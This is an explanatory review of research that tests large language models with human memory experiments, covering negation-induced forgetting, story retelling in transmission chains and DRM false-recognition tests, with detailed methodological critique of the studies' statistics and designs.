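# Human-like memory biases in large language models, and how to test for them

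## What does memory mean for a person and for a language model?

Human-like memory biases in large language models are regular patterns in what a model reproduces, leaves out or wrongly reports having seen that resemble patterns psychologists have documented in people. A large language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Researchers now test these models with experiments designed for human volunteers, in which the subject is given a list of words or a short story, interrupted, and then tested. In *Negation-Induced Forgetting in LLMs*, Capuano, Boschert and Kaup (2025) ask whether a human bias can emerge from training alone, without anyone designing the model to have it. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) want models that can stand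 in for students when trying out a teaching program, and a model that forgets nothing is of little use for that.

Both projects borrow the word "memory" from psychology. Noba's textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* divides memory into encoding (the initial learning), storage (keeping the material over time) and retrieval (getting it back). In a behavioural experiment, the experimenter sees only what the subject says or writes at the end and has to infer what happened during encoding and storage. Much of the difficulty with models comes from that inference.

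### How a memory experiment works

A typical memory experiment has a study phase, a delay and a test. The subject reads or hears some material, does something unrelated for a while, and is then tested on the material. The unrelated activity keeps subjects from repeating the material to themselves. Psychologists call such a procedure a paradigm once its materials, steps and scoring have become standard. In *Specialized recall procedures*, Lohnas, Polyn and Kahana (2026) name recall and recognition as the two classic procedures for studying memory of recent events.

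In free recall, the subject reproduces the material in any order, without cues. Capuano and colleagues tested this with a 62-sentence story about two university students, Montse and Jordi. The model read the story, answered yes-or-no questions about it, in most runs wrote computer code as a filler task, and then had to recall as much of the story as possible. The researchers split each sentence into a character, a verb and an object, and gave one point for each part the model recalled.

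In a recognition test, the subject judges items one at a time as old (studied) or new. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) had models study facts that each placed a person in a location, 32 of them in the basic version, and then answer questions. Half the questions matched a studied fact. The other half were foils, unstudied items that re-paired the same people and locations. If a list put a baker in the museum and a pilot in the garden, a foil might ask whether the baker is in the garden. Every word in that question is familiar, so the model has to remember the pairing to answer correctly.

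Such a test gives a hit rate, the share of studied items that the subject judges old, and a false-alarm rate, the share of foils that the subject judges old. Neither means much alone, since a subject who always answers "old" would have a perfect hit rate even with no memory of the items. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two imaginary people who each view 1,000 objects. Tim later recognises 900 of them and John 800, but Tim also says "old" to 500 objects he never saw, and John to only 150. Tim may have the higher hit rate simply because he is more willing to say "old".

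### Separating memory from a readiness to say "old"

The usual remedy is a measure called d′ (d-prime), which combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so a proportion of .50 becomes 0. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a hit rate of .9332 and a false-alarm rate of .3085. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.0. A d′ of zero would mean that the subject cannot tell old from new. If the same subject became more cautious and required one standard deviation more familiarity before saying "old", the hit rate would drop to about .69 and the false-alarm rate to about .07, but d′ would still be 2.0 because the subject's memory had not changed.

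This works if the familiarity of old and new items follows bell curves of equal width. Brady and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. The example above uses invented data in which Tim has the better memory, yet his d′ is 1.28 and John's is 1.88. If Tim used John's stricter standard, he would score 850 hits and 100 false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2.32. Brady and colleagues recommend that researchers who only want to know which memory is stronger ask people which of two items they saw.

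A second problem matters more for models, because their hit rates are often exactly 1, and z of 1 is infinite. The most common fix, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of studied items on the test. A perfect hit rate becomes .975 with 20 items, which gives a z of 1.96, and .9975 with 200 items, which gives a z of 2.81. The d′ of a flawless subject therefore depends partly on the length of the test, so two near-perfect models should be compared on tests of equal length.

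With many language models, an experimenter can also see how probable each answer was. Cao and colleagues turn these probabilities into a log-odds score, the logarithm of the probability of "old" divided by the probability of "new". If "old" has a probability of .9 and "new" .1, the ratio is 9 and its natural logarithm is about 2.2. Equal probabilities give 0, and a negative score means "new" was more probable. The score shows differences that the answer alone does not. Suppose the probability of "old" is .001 for one foil and .40 for another. A model that picks the likelier answer rejects both, but their scores are −6.9 and −0.4, and the second foil came close to a false alarm. Cao and colleagues treat the score as graded evidence behind the answer, without assuming that it works like the activation of a memory in psychological theory.

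### Why psychologists study errors

Two subjects can get the same memory score in different ways, and their mistakes may be the only visible difference. Conrad (1964), in *Acoustic Confusions in Immediate Memory*, showed 387 trainee telephonists sequences of six letters on a screen, one letter every three quarters of a second, and had them write each sequence down in order. Conrad then took the sequences with exactly one wrong letter and looked at which letter people had written in place of the right one. Counting mistakes would have measured how much people could hold in memory, but not how they stored it. The wrong letter tended to sound like the right one, such as P for B, even though people had only seen the letters. Another 300 people listened to spoken letters through noise, and they largely confused the same letters that the first group had confused in memory (a rank correlation of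 +0.64). Conrad concluded that most people had put the letters into words rather than storing them as shapes.

Errors can also rule out a theory. In the "chaining" account of memory for sequences, each item prompts recall of the next, so an item that is easy to confuse with others should make errors on the following item more likely. Henson, Norris and colleagues (1996), in *Unchained memory*, alternated confusable items with distinct ones and found that the confusable items often had no influence on recall of the distinct ones, which is hard to reconcile with chaining.

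The same method distinguishes models from people. Wang and colleagues told models to imitate a person with a limited memory and had them repeat strings of digits. Some models' scores moved towards the human range, but 87% of the models' wrong answers had the correct number of digits, compared with 55% of people's.

A memory bias is a systematic pattern in what a subject remembers, forgets or falsely remembers. A capacity limit is a ceiling on how much the subject can hold at once. The people whom Wang and colleagues tested could repeat 6.88 digits on average, which is a measure of capacity and doesn't show which digits they forget. The effect that Capuano and colleagues looked for is a bias. People who watch someone drink white wine are later more likely to forget that there was wine at all if they correctly answered "no" to a question about red wine than if they correctly answered "yes"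 to one about white wine. Whether a subject shows this effect need not depend on how much it can remember. Judgement biases such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate towards it, need not involve memory, because they can occur with every relevant fact in plain view.

### Where a language model can hold information

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls this choice. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. At higher settings, it picks less probable tokens more often. Repeated runs of one model can therefore differ much as volunteers do, but the differences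 come from random draws rather than from different individuals.

Earlier text affects the prediction through an operation called attention. As the model processes each token, it compares that token with all the ones before it and takes the most information from those that match best. A sentence therefore does not lose influence merely because it came much earlier. However, models do not use every part of a long text equally well. Cao and colleagues cite several studies in which information from the middle of the input had less influence.

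A language model can draw on information from three places. The weights are numbers that are set in training and do not change during an experiment. They hold information the model can use without being shown it, such as the capital of France or the fact that "bed" goes with "sleep". The context window is the text the model can read while it produces an answer: the instructions, the study material, and its own earlier replies. An external store holds notes that the model writes outside that window and that software feeds back later. Wang and colleagues built a store with four slots, because psychologists estimate that people can keep about four "chunks" in mind at once. The model reads the material and writes labelled summaries into the slots. A fresh call to the model then includes only the contents of the slots and the question.

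A language model's weights and context window correspond poorly to human long-term and short-term memory. A person may remember taking part in an experiment for years, whereas the experiment leaves no trace in a model's weights. A modern context window can also hold a whole book word for word, far more than human short-term memory can hold.

Most of the experiments test memory for a list or story in the context window, but the weights also affect the results. A model could wrongly report that "sleep" was on a list such as bed, rest and tired, but only because training has already linked those words. The weights may also store the experiment's materials or published results if these were in the training text, and a human-like answer could then be repeated from that text.

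### The open-book problem

Volunteers in a memory experiment can no longer see the list when they are tested, but a language model usually still has the list in its context window, in the original wording, so its test is something like an open-book exam.

A delay therefore affects people and models differently. Cao and colleagues reproduce human data in which the probability of recall drops sharply within the first minute. In *Is Pupil Activity Associated With the Strength of Memory Signal for Words*, people looked for repeated words in a running series, and their sensitivity (d′) fell as the gap between the two appearances grew from one item to eight. Waiting doesn't change the text a model reads, and a filler task adds text after the story but leaves the story unchanged.

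The results so far fit this. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the model recognised every studied word, whether or not arithmetic problems came between the word list and the test. In the pilot study by Capuano and colleagues, a programming task before recall made no significant difference to how much ChatGPT-3.5 recalled. The two groups had 18 and 19 conversations, so this is weak evidence of no effect, though no effect is what we would expect if the model can still read the earlier text.

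A language model can make recognition errors even when everything it studied is still in its context. Cao and colleagues also ran a much longer test, with nearly two thousand questions in a single growing context. The model kept accepting almost all the studied pairs to the end, but it accepted more and more of the foils as well. Since all the text was still there, the errors looked more like confusion between items than loss of them. Omissions in free recall are also hard to interpret. If a model leaves a sentence out when retelling a story, it may have failed to use that sentence, or it may have written a summary when the experimenter wanted everything. The output can be described as "forgetting" in both cases, but the model still had access to the sentence.

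A language model can lose access to text it has already read. In the four-slot design of Wang and colleagues, anything the model left out of its notes is unavailable at the test. A conversation that outgrows the context window has a similar effect, because the model can no longer read all of it. But this forgetting follows from a limit that an engineer set, and how much it resembles human forgetting depends on how the model fills the notes.

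### Three claims behind the word "human-like"

Researchers who call a model's memory human-like may be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the model's answers show the human pattern. In the wine example, the model reproduces facts tied to a correct "no" less often than facts tied to a correct "yes". Comparing the two averages can establish this, given enough runs and scores that aren't bunched at the top or bottom of the scale.

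A stronger claim is that the pattern arises under the same conditions as in people. To test it, an experimenter has to vary the conditions and see whether the effect grows, shrinks or disappears where it does in human subjects. If an effect appeared with one wording of the instructions but vanished with another of the same meaning, it would satisfy the modest claim but cast doubt on this one. The open-book problem is most serious for this claim, because the length of the delay, one of the most basic conditions in human research, has no real counterpart while the study text stays in the model's context.

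The strongest claim is that the same kind of process produces the pattern in people and in language models. Cao and colleagues explicitly decline to make this claim. They point out that models of memory with incompatible assumptions can generate the same phenomena, which was a problem for theories of human memory long before anyone tested a language model. Capuano and colleagues suggest that a model may give less attention to information near a negation, but they tested only the model's answers, not its internal processing. Support for their hypothesis would have to come from measurements of attention itself, or from a pattern of errors that rival explanations don't predict. Conrad found such a pattern in people, who confused letters that sound alike. This would be expected if they stored the letters verbally, but not if they stored them as shapes.

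## What do models leave out when they recall a story?

When people retell a story from memory, they leave out some details more often than others, and researchers have looked for the same patterns in language models. The study closest to a human experiment tests how answering "no" to a question about a fact affects later recall of that fact. Other studies have a model retell a story several times and track which kinds of events remain.

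### How answering "no" affects human memory

Negation-induced forgetting is the tendency to forget something more often after correctly denying a wrong detail about it than after correctly confirming a true one. Mayo, Schul and Rosenthal (2014) illustrate it with the wine example in *If You Negate, You May Forget*, but they tested it with other material.

In the first experiment, 40 students watched an eight-minute video tour of an apartment and then judged 16 statements about objects in it. After seeing a blue carpet, for example, a student might read that it was blue (correct answer "yes") or yellow (correct answer "no"). After 20 minutes of unrelated work, the students took a recognition test that listed the objects, without describing them, among 16 foils. They failed to recognise 12.3% of the objects for which they had correctly answered "no" and 5.5% of those for which they had correctly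 answered "yes".

Three more experiments found a difference in the same direction. The last is the best comparison for the work on models because it used free recall. Students read 59 sentences about a typical morning on the way to university, imagined each scene, and judged 20 statements, half of which changed a detail. After the break, they had 12 minutes to write down whatever they remembered. They left out 25.4% of the details after a correct "no" and 16.9% after a correct "yes". Mayo and colleagues counted a detail as remembered if the student mentioned it in any form. Students who had read that the bus was 15 minutes late, and correctly denied that it was 10 minutes late, tended to leave out the delay altogether and hardly ever wrote down the false version.

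People remember an object better after answering "no" to a statement about it than after seeing no statement at all. In the second experiment, a group that skipped the statements later failed to recognise 16.8% of the objects, while people who answered them failed to recognise 5.3% after "no" and 2.5% after "yes". Thinking about an object again strengthens the memory of it, but answering "no" reduces this benefit.

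The effect is easy to confuse with two others. In the first, denying something that was never there can create a false memory of it. Mayo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people correctly denied that an apartment contained an umbrella stand and later tended to report having seen one. *There was not, they did not* also deals with negated things that people later recall as real. The second effect comes from lying. Nair and Reddy (2026), in *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, review experiments in which people falsely denied what they had seen. The most consistent result was that these people later forgot having discussed the details with the interviewer.

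### Why a "no" might weaken memory

Mayo and colleagues favour an explanation based on inhibition. In their account, a person denying that the carpet was yellow briefly pictures a yellow carpet and then suppresses the picture, and the suppression spreads to the memory of the carpet itself. The review *Inhibitory Mechanisms in the Processing of Negations* provides some independent support, reporting that people respond more slowly and make more errors when tested on a concept that a sentence has just negated. But Mayo and colleagues admit that none of their four experiments tested the mechanism.

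Interference might explain the effect instead, because a false statement leaves a person with two versions of the carpet in memory, and these may compete. In *The negation-induced forgetting effect remains even after reducing associative interference*, Zang, Beltrán and colleagues (2023) first repeated the effect with a story about one person. They then used a story about two people, so that true and false statements could have the same content and differ only in which person they assigned it to. People still recalled the denied facts less well. In a later conference talk, *Negation induced forgetting beyond semantic associative interference*, Beltrán reported the effect in two further procedures designed to make "yes" and "no" answers equally complex. Beltrán accepts that interference may have contributed to earlier results and says the mechanism is unclear.

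People may also have forgotten the object before anyone asked about it. Someone with no memory of the carpet may well answer "no" when asked whether it was yellow, and that answer counts as correct. The correct "no" answers would then include more objects that people had already forgotten. Mayo and colleagues point out that people should then make fewer errors on statements that call for a "no". But error rates were similar for both kinds of statement in all four experiments, so the researchers think earlier forgetting played little part.

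### The same experiment with three language models

Capuano and colleagues adapted their story about Montse and Jordi from the two-person story by Zang and colleagues. The adapted story had 44 experimental sentences, 10 baseline sentences that the model never had to verify, and eight fillers, which the researchers excluded from the analysis. In the story, for example, Montse studies psychology and Jordi studies informatics. The model judged 22 statements in the verification task. The correct answer was "yes" for "The person who is a psychology student is Montse" and "no" for "The person who is an informatics student is Montse". A second version of the story reversed which statements were true, so that a difference between "yes" and "no" facts could not come from some facts being more memorable.

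In every run of the main experiments, the filler task was writing a home page for a personal finance tracker. About half of the pilot runs used Python programming. After the free recall, the researchers calculated the share of the character, verb and object points that the model had missed, counting only facts that it had verified correctly.

For the pilot, the researchers collected 40 conversations with ChatGPT-3.5 as part of a psychology course. From the results, they calculated that they would need at least 80 runs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the same size. They then registered their plans publicly and ran GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B 100 times each.

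| Model | Runs | Accuracy when the answer was "yes" | Accuracy when the answer was "no" | Effect of "no" on recall failure | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 (pilot) | 40 | 75% | 83% | more failures (F = 4.64) | .03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 93% | 95% | β = 0.011 | .058 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 94% | 95% | β = 0.001 | .92 |

The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if "yes" and "no" had the same effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below .05. The β is the estimated increase in the failure rate, so GPT-4o-mini missed about 1.1 percentage points more after a "no", and Llama-3-70B about 0.1. The students in Mayo and colleagues' free-recall experiment showed a difference of 8.5 points, although the scoring was different. F is a test statistic and doesn't measure the size of the difference.

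Only ChatGPT-3.5 showed a significant effect, and that was in the pilot. In the two preregistered experiments, the effect narrowly missed the significance threshold for GPT-4o-mini and missed it by a wide margin for Llama-3-70B.

Capuano and colleagues suggest that the two later models may have scored too high for an effect to show. A model that recalls nearly everything omits too few facts to reveal a pattern. Mayo and colleagues had the same problem in their second experiment, where eight of the 15 objects were never forgotten and the comparison across objects was no longer significant. The Llama-3-70B result is therefore only weak evidence against the effect. It is still some evidence, because the model recalled the verified sentences 4.4 points better than the baseline ones (p < .05), so its scores were not too high to show any difference at all. A difference between "yes" and "no" facts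 would have been harder to detect, since all of these facts belonged to the better-recalled group.

People remember an object better after answering any question about it, and the baseline sentences allow a test for the same benefit in models. ChatGPT-3.5 recalled denied facts less well than confirmed ones but showed no significant benefit from answering questions (p = .21). Llama-3-70B showed the benefit but no effect of answering "no". Neither effect was significant in GPT-4o-mini. None of the three models reproduced the whole pattern that Mayo and colleagues found in their recognition test with people.

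### Did the "no" cause the omissions?

ChatGPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate on statements that called for a "no" (83%) than on those that called for a "yes" (75%; p = .016). The people tested by Zang and colleagues showed no such gap (85.3% and 86.9%). Capuano and colleagues mention this contrast but don't discuss what it means for the recall result. Mayo and colleagues said that higher accuracy on "no" statements would point to a failure before the first question, and they could dismiss that explanation only because they didn't find this pattern.

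Suppose that ChatGPT-3.5 either used the right sentence of the story, and so answered correctly, or guessed. The two accuracy figures then imply that it used the right sentence for 58% of the statements and guessed on the other 42%, guessing "no" more often than "yes". Lucky guesses would make up 30% of its correct answers on "no" statements (25 of the 83 percentage points) and 23% on "yes" statements (17 of the 75). If the model was also more likely to omit facts it had only guessed about, its recall of denied facts would be worse even if saying "no" had no effect on recall.

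On these assumptions, the imbalance could produce a difference in recall of up to 7 percentage points, though probably much less. The same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives a maximum of 2 points, more than the 1.1 points observed. Real behaviour is surely less tidy than this all-or-nothing model, but counting only correct answers doesn't remove the problem, because lucky guesses are still included.

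Capuano and colleagues report that they excluded 8.6% of the observations for wrong answers, which can make this selection look weaker than it was. The accuracy figures imply that about 21% of the answers were wrong. The two numbers agree if the 8.6% is a share of all 54 scored sentences, including the baseline ones, because 21% of 22 statements is about 4.6, or 8.6% of 54. So the paper probably contains no error, but the comparison between "yes" and "no" lost about a fifth of its facts, with more lost on the "yes" side (25%) than on the "no" side (17%).

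The verification task also adds to the text that the model reads when it writes its recall. After a "yes" statement, that text contains the true pairing twice, once in the story and once in the statement. After a "no" statement, it contains the true pairing once, a false pairing once, and the model's own "No". The extra true copy could explain better recall of confirmed facts, and the false copy could lead the model to attach a fact to the wrong person. Using two protagonists keeps the wording of true and false statements alike, but a false statement still has to contain a false pairing.

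The scoring makes it harder to tell whether ChatGPT-3.5 left out the denied facts or mixed up the two students. If a model wrote that Montse studies informatics, it would presumably lose the point for the character and keep the other two. Mayo and colleagues would have counted that detail as remembered, since they gave credit for any mention. Capuano and colleagues report a combined failure rate that includes both swapped names and missing facts. Separate counts would show which error ChatGPT-3.5 made.

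### Later work on negation

No published study appears to have replicated this experiment with newer models. The closest later work, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), tested how recent models process the word "not", using questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37–71% of cases, the models gave the same answer as they had without the "not", in this example "Madrid".

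Yoon and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that certain attention heads work with other components to suppress the original answer and promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". In accounts of human negation, the original answer instead helps people work out what to exclude.

Capuano and colleagues suggest that models pay less attention to information near a negation, and models do contain components that suppress an answer when a question negates it. However, the evidence for these components comes from questions about capitals, which contain the word "not" and draw on facts in the weights. The facts about Montse and Jordi are in the context window, and the statements that give them contain no negation, though the model's own reply does. Leaving out "Madrid" is also the correct response to a question that excludes it, whereas the recall task asks for every fact in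 the story. The components make a link between negation and omission more plausible, but they don't show that one exists in story recall.

### Retelling a story in a chain

Psychologists also study omissions with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game. One person reads a story and retells it, the next person reads only the retelling, and so on. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, ran such chains with the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT-3. They took material from five experiments with people and registered their predictions in advance. For each experiment, they ran five chains of three steps, giving the model its own previous output to retell, and recorded which pieces of the original information remained.

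| ChatGPT-3 kept more of | than of | Difference in share kept |
|---|---|---|
| details that fit gender stereotypes | details that go against them | 5.8 points |
| negative events (sitting near a man with a nasty cold) | positive events (a move to business class) | 11.7 points |
| social information (a student's affair with a professor) | non-social information (the weather) | 32.1 points |
| threats (a shoe strap that can cause sprained ankles) | other negative or neutral statements | 52.3 points |
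| negative, social or biologically counterintuitive details in invented creation myths | other details | 7.6 points |

All five differences were significant and went in the direction found in people. When a detail was ambiguous, ChatGPT-3's retellings also mostly made it negative. One such detail was a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft.

These results are weaker evidence about language models in general than readers might infer from the p-values. Five chains that start from the same story and prompt produce similar text, so they show that ChatGPT-3 treated this story consistently, but not that it would treat another story the same way. Most of the experiments used a single story, in which the negative events may also have been the ones that moved the plot along. Acerbi and Stubbersfield recommend testing each bias with several stories.

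Most of the change happened in the first step of the chain, and the later retellings were fairly stable, so a single summary would have been enough to produce the biases. Longer chains may behave differently. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) argues that biases too small to notice in one output can build up over repeated retellings.

### Do newer models favour the same content?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought it plausible that later models would show most of the same biases, since their training was similar. Nobody seems to have rerun the five experiments, but related studies have mixed results.

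The largest study, Ghafouri and Ferrara's *Lost Before Translation* (2026), used Gemini 3.0 Flash and ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each text. Each step was a fresh call to the model, which saw only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next AI agent. One text was a 195-word news article about library renovations, in which the researchers tracked 26 pieces of information. On average 8.8 survived, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but quotations, percentages and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared within a few steps.

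Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed along social media posts about a change of job and had a language model rate their tone from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive). Angry posts became less negative, moving from 1.28 to 2.24, while joyful posts barely changed. In another of their tests, posts that started out positive drifted towards neutral, and an excited one ended up slightly negative (from 5.89 to 3.01). Together, these results fit a general muting of emotion better than a preference for good news, which would be the opposite of the negativity bias in ChatGPT-3. The ratings also measure the tone of a whole message, whereas Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which events were kept.

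Single summaries don't show a consistent preference for negative content either. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) covers four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. When these models summarised news interviews, most changes of tone were from neutral to negative or from negative to neutral. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. The direction depended on the material, so a bias found in one story may come from the story as much as from the model.

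### Is an omission a failure of memory?

Acerbi and Stubbersfield told ChatGPT-3 to summarise the story and make it shorter, and added that "if necessary you can omit some information". A model that leaves out the move to business class is therefore following the prompt. Its choice of what to omit can still be biased, and this may matter a great deal to someone who reads only the summary. But the experiment gives no reason to think that the model could not have reported the missing events.

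Human retellings raise the same problem, since people may favour some content because they noticed it more, remember it better, or think it worth telling. Acerbi and Stubbersfield cite later research suggesting that the human preference for stereotypical details comes from the wish to communicate rather than from memory. In the original human chains, early retellings favoured details that went against the stereotype, whereas ChatGPT-3 favoured stereotypical details from the first step. Acerbi and Stubbersfield therefore use the term "content biases", and they attribute the model's biases to its training text.

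Instructions can change what a model leaves out even when the source text stays the same. At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara gave Gemini the final message again and asked it to share the information with a human reader. Among the posts that started out anxious, 96% were still recognisably anxious before this step and only 27% after it. More than half had become hopeful. The anxious text was in the prompt, so the loss can't have come from a failure to retain it. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a related concern about telephone-game studies that tell models to pass messages on "as accurately as possible", since this wording may keep the content stable.

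The set-up even affects whether a message gets shorter or longer. People tend to shorten a message as they pass it on. In *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), 15 model agents prompted to paraphrase and not to copy tended to make the message longer. Gemini, which had to pass on the important parts, cut the article about the libraries from 195 words to about 50.

Something closer to forgetting does happen between the steps of a chain. Each call can read all of its own input, but if the first call leaves out a percentage, the second never receives it and cannot report it. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that asking for a version for human readers restored almost none of the lost facts, with the average rising from 8.7 to 8.8.

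Capuano and colleagues asked for as much of the story as possible, which tests memory better than asking for a summary. But story recall seems unusually sensitive to instructions. Wang and colleagues had nine models read a short story and reproduce it in as much detail as they could, then measured how similar in meaning the result was to the original. With plain instructions, the models came close to a perfect score. When the prompt told them to imitate a person with a limited memory, most models reproduced less than they could have, and their scores moved clearly closer to those of people. Story recall was the only one of the study's ten tasks where such prompts had a large and consistent effect.

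The prompts did not include an instruction to forget anything about Montse and Jordi, but ChatGPT-3.5 may still have condensed the story. The model had also just verified the analyzed facts correctly, even if some of those answers were guesses, so it is safer to describe most of the omitted facts as "left out" than as "forgotten".

Mayo and colleagues have evidence that people forget details rather than just leave them out. In three of their four experiments, they gave students a recognition test, asking directly whether there had been a carpet in the apartment. A student who remembered the carpet but hadn't thought it worth mentioning could have said "yes". Capuano and colleagues tested the models only with free recall, which can't show whether a model could have reported a fact it left out.

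## Do models recognise things they were never shown?

People sometimes remember seeing a word that was never there. Psychologists usually study this error with the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure. Subjects study a list of words such as bed, rest, awake and dream, all closely related to a missing word, "sleep". The missing word is called the critical lure. They then take a recognition test that mixes studied words with critical lures and unrelated new words.

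In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people study lists of 12 words, all related to a word that wasn't on the list, and recall them straight away. People recalled the missing word 40% of the time. Recognition tests can produce even more errors. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, 120 people judged 85% of the studied words old, along with 68% of the missing related words, called critical lures. They judged only 3% of the unrelated words old, so they weren't simply saying "old" to everything.

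Some word lists produce much more false recognition than others. *False memory formation in cannabis users* cites published norms that range from 45% false recognition for the lure "fruit" to 84% for "cold". The effect can also be small in people. *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories* used lists with three critical lures each, and people accepted only 19% of the lures, compared with 6% of unrelated words.

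The error is hard to prevent, though. *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm* (Coane, McBride and colleagues, 2021) reviews research showing that four or five related words are enough to produce the error and that it can last for weeks or months. Warning people about the missing word reduces the error without eliminating it. People are often very confident that they saw the word, and many say they remember it appearing.

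### Why people remember the missing word

One explanation is that reading "bed" and "rest" activates related words in a person's memory, including "sleep". If the person later can't tell where this activation came from, "sleep" seems to have been on the list. Another explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, is that people store the exact words and the general meaning of the list separately, and remember the meaning for longer. They then mistake "sleep" for a word on the list because it fits that meaning.

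According to global-matching theories, people compare a test word with everything they have stored and add up the matches. "Sleep" partly matches every word on the list, so its total can be as high as that of a word that was on the list. This explanation needs neither a network of associations nor a separate memory for meaning. Coane and colleagues conclude that no single theory readily explains all the results.

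A good record of the exact words should protect against the error under any of these theories. Models still have the word list in their context when they are tested, so we expect them to make fewer DRM errors than people, even if training has taught them the same associations.

### How often did GPT-4.1 accept the lures?

Cao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words each, closely following the original human procedure. The test had 48 words: 24 from the studied lists, the eight critical lures of those lists, and 16 words connected with four unstudied lists. GPT-4.1 judged all the studied words to be old, along with 11.4% of the critical lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Two smaller open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected every lure.

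De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*. They tested six open models on 12 lists, asking about 168 words one after another in a single conversation. They used 30 versions of the prompt, combining three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts, so that the results wouldn't depend on any one version.

| Subjects | Studied words judged old | Critical lures judged old | Other new words judged old |
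|---|---|---|---|
| People, *False Memory ≠ False Memory* | 85% | 68% | 3% |
| People, lists with three lures | 73% | 19% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1, Cao and colleagues | 100% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, de Langis and colleagues | 99.8% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.8% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.3% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |

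Qwen2 7B accepted the most lures, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it shows no DRM effect. Gemma 2 9B shows the clearest effect, accepting a fifth of the lures and none of the unrelated words. The larger model in each family accepted almost no lures. De Langis and colleagues think that models hold the list more reliably than human short-term memory does.

Cao and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the human effect. The direction matches, but the effect is much smaller in GPT-4.1. Compared with other new words, GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often, while people in the standard test accepted them more than 20 times as often. When d′ is calculated with lures in place of studied words, it is 2.35 for people and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Even the human lists with three lures give 0.70.

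The small number of lures is a bigger problem than the size of the effect. Each run tested only eight. If every run used the same lists, GPT-4.1 could have reached 11.4% by accepting the same lure in about nine runs out of ten and always rejecting the other seven, so the result could reflect one word rather than a general tendency. Cao and colleagues don't state how many runs they did with GPT-4.1. If the rate is a simple proportion, there must have been at least 11, because no smaller number of eight-lure tests gives 11.4%. More runs with the same lists would make the figure more precise, but they wouldn't show whether other lists have the same effect.

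The zeros for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are also weak evidence, because Cao and colleagues ran these models only once. A model that accepts 6.8% of lures, as Llama 3.1 8B did in the larger study, would reject all eight lures in 57% of such tests. Accepting zero out of eight is statistically compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 31%.

Cao and colleagues also use false alarms to lures as their measure of "generalization", reasoning that a model that accepts "sleep" is extending what it learned from the studied words. They list false memory and generalization as separate human-like effects, but the same answers support both, so a tally of how human-like a model is should count them only once.

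### Recognition without errors, and recall with many

*Memory GAPS* (Chauvet, 2024) gives some evidence on the same question using a different procedure, the "Tulving test". It adapts an experiment by the psychologist Endel Tulving that compares recognition with recall, and it tests one Mistral-7B model. The model received 48 words to remember and then 32 cue words. Some cues were on the list, and others were associated with a listed word, rhymed with one, or were unrelated. The model was asked to say whether each cue was on the list in the recognition task, and to find a word on the list that the cue brought to mind in the recall task.

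When each prompt repeated the list, the model recognised every studied word and made no false alarms. Tulving's human subjects recognised 78% of the studied words and wrongly accepted 15% of the associates. This is a weaker test of false recognition than DRM, because each cue is associated with one studied word rather than a whole list. Still, the result is consistent with the low error rates of most models in the DRM tests.

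The model did much worse at recall. Given a word from the list as a cue, it produced the right word 46% of the time, compared with 69% for people. But the cue itself is an odd answer to a request for an associated word, so the model may have misunderstood the task. In a later version, Chauvet found that the model mostly answered such cues with correct associates, whether or not those associates were on the list.

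In this later version, the list appeared only at the start of a conversation, and the results are hard to use. The model said "old" to 46% of the studied words, 47% of the associates, 50% of the rhymes and 41% of the unrelated words, which is what we would expect from guessing. When asked to name each word by its position on the list, it gave words from some other list, which in one run was all fruit. The model may not have had usable access to the studied words, in which case the test doesn't compare recall with recognition.

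### What happens without the exact words?

Some software for storing text keeps only an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or passage. Words with similar meanings have similar numbers. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) converted all 24 published DRM lists into embeddings and accepted a test word whenever it was similar enough to the studied words. The critical lures passed more often than unrelated words on every list. The system had no associations beyond those in the embeddings, and nobody designed it to make false memories.

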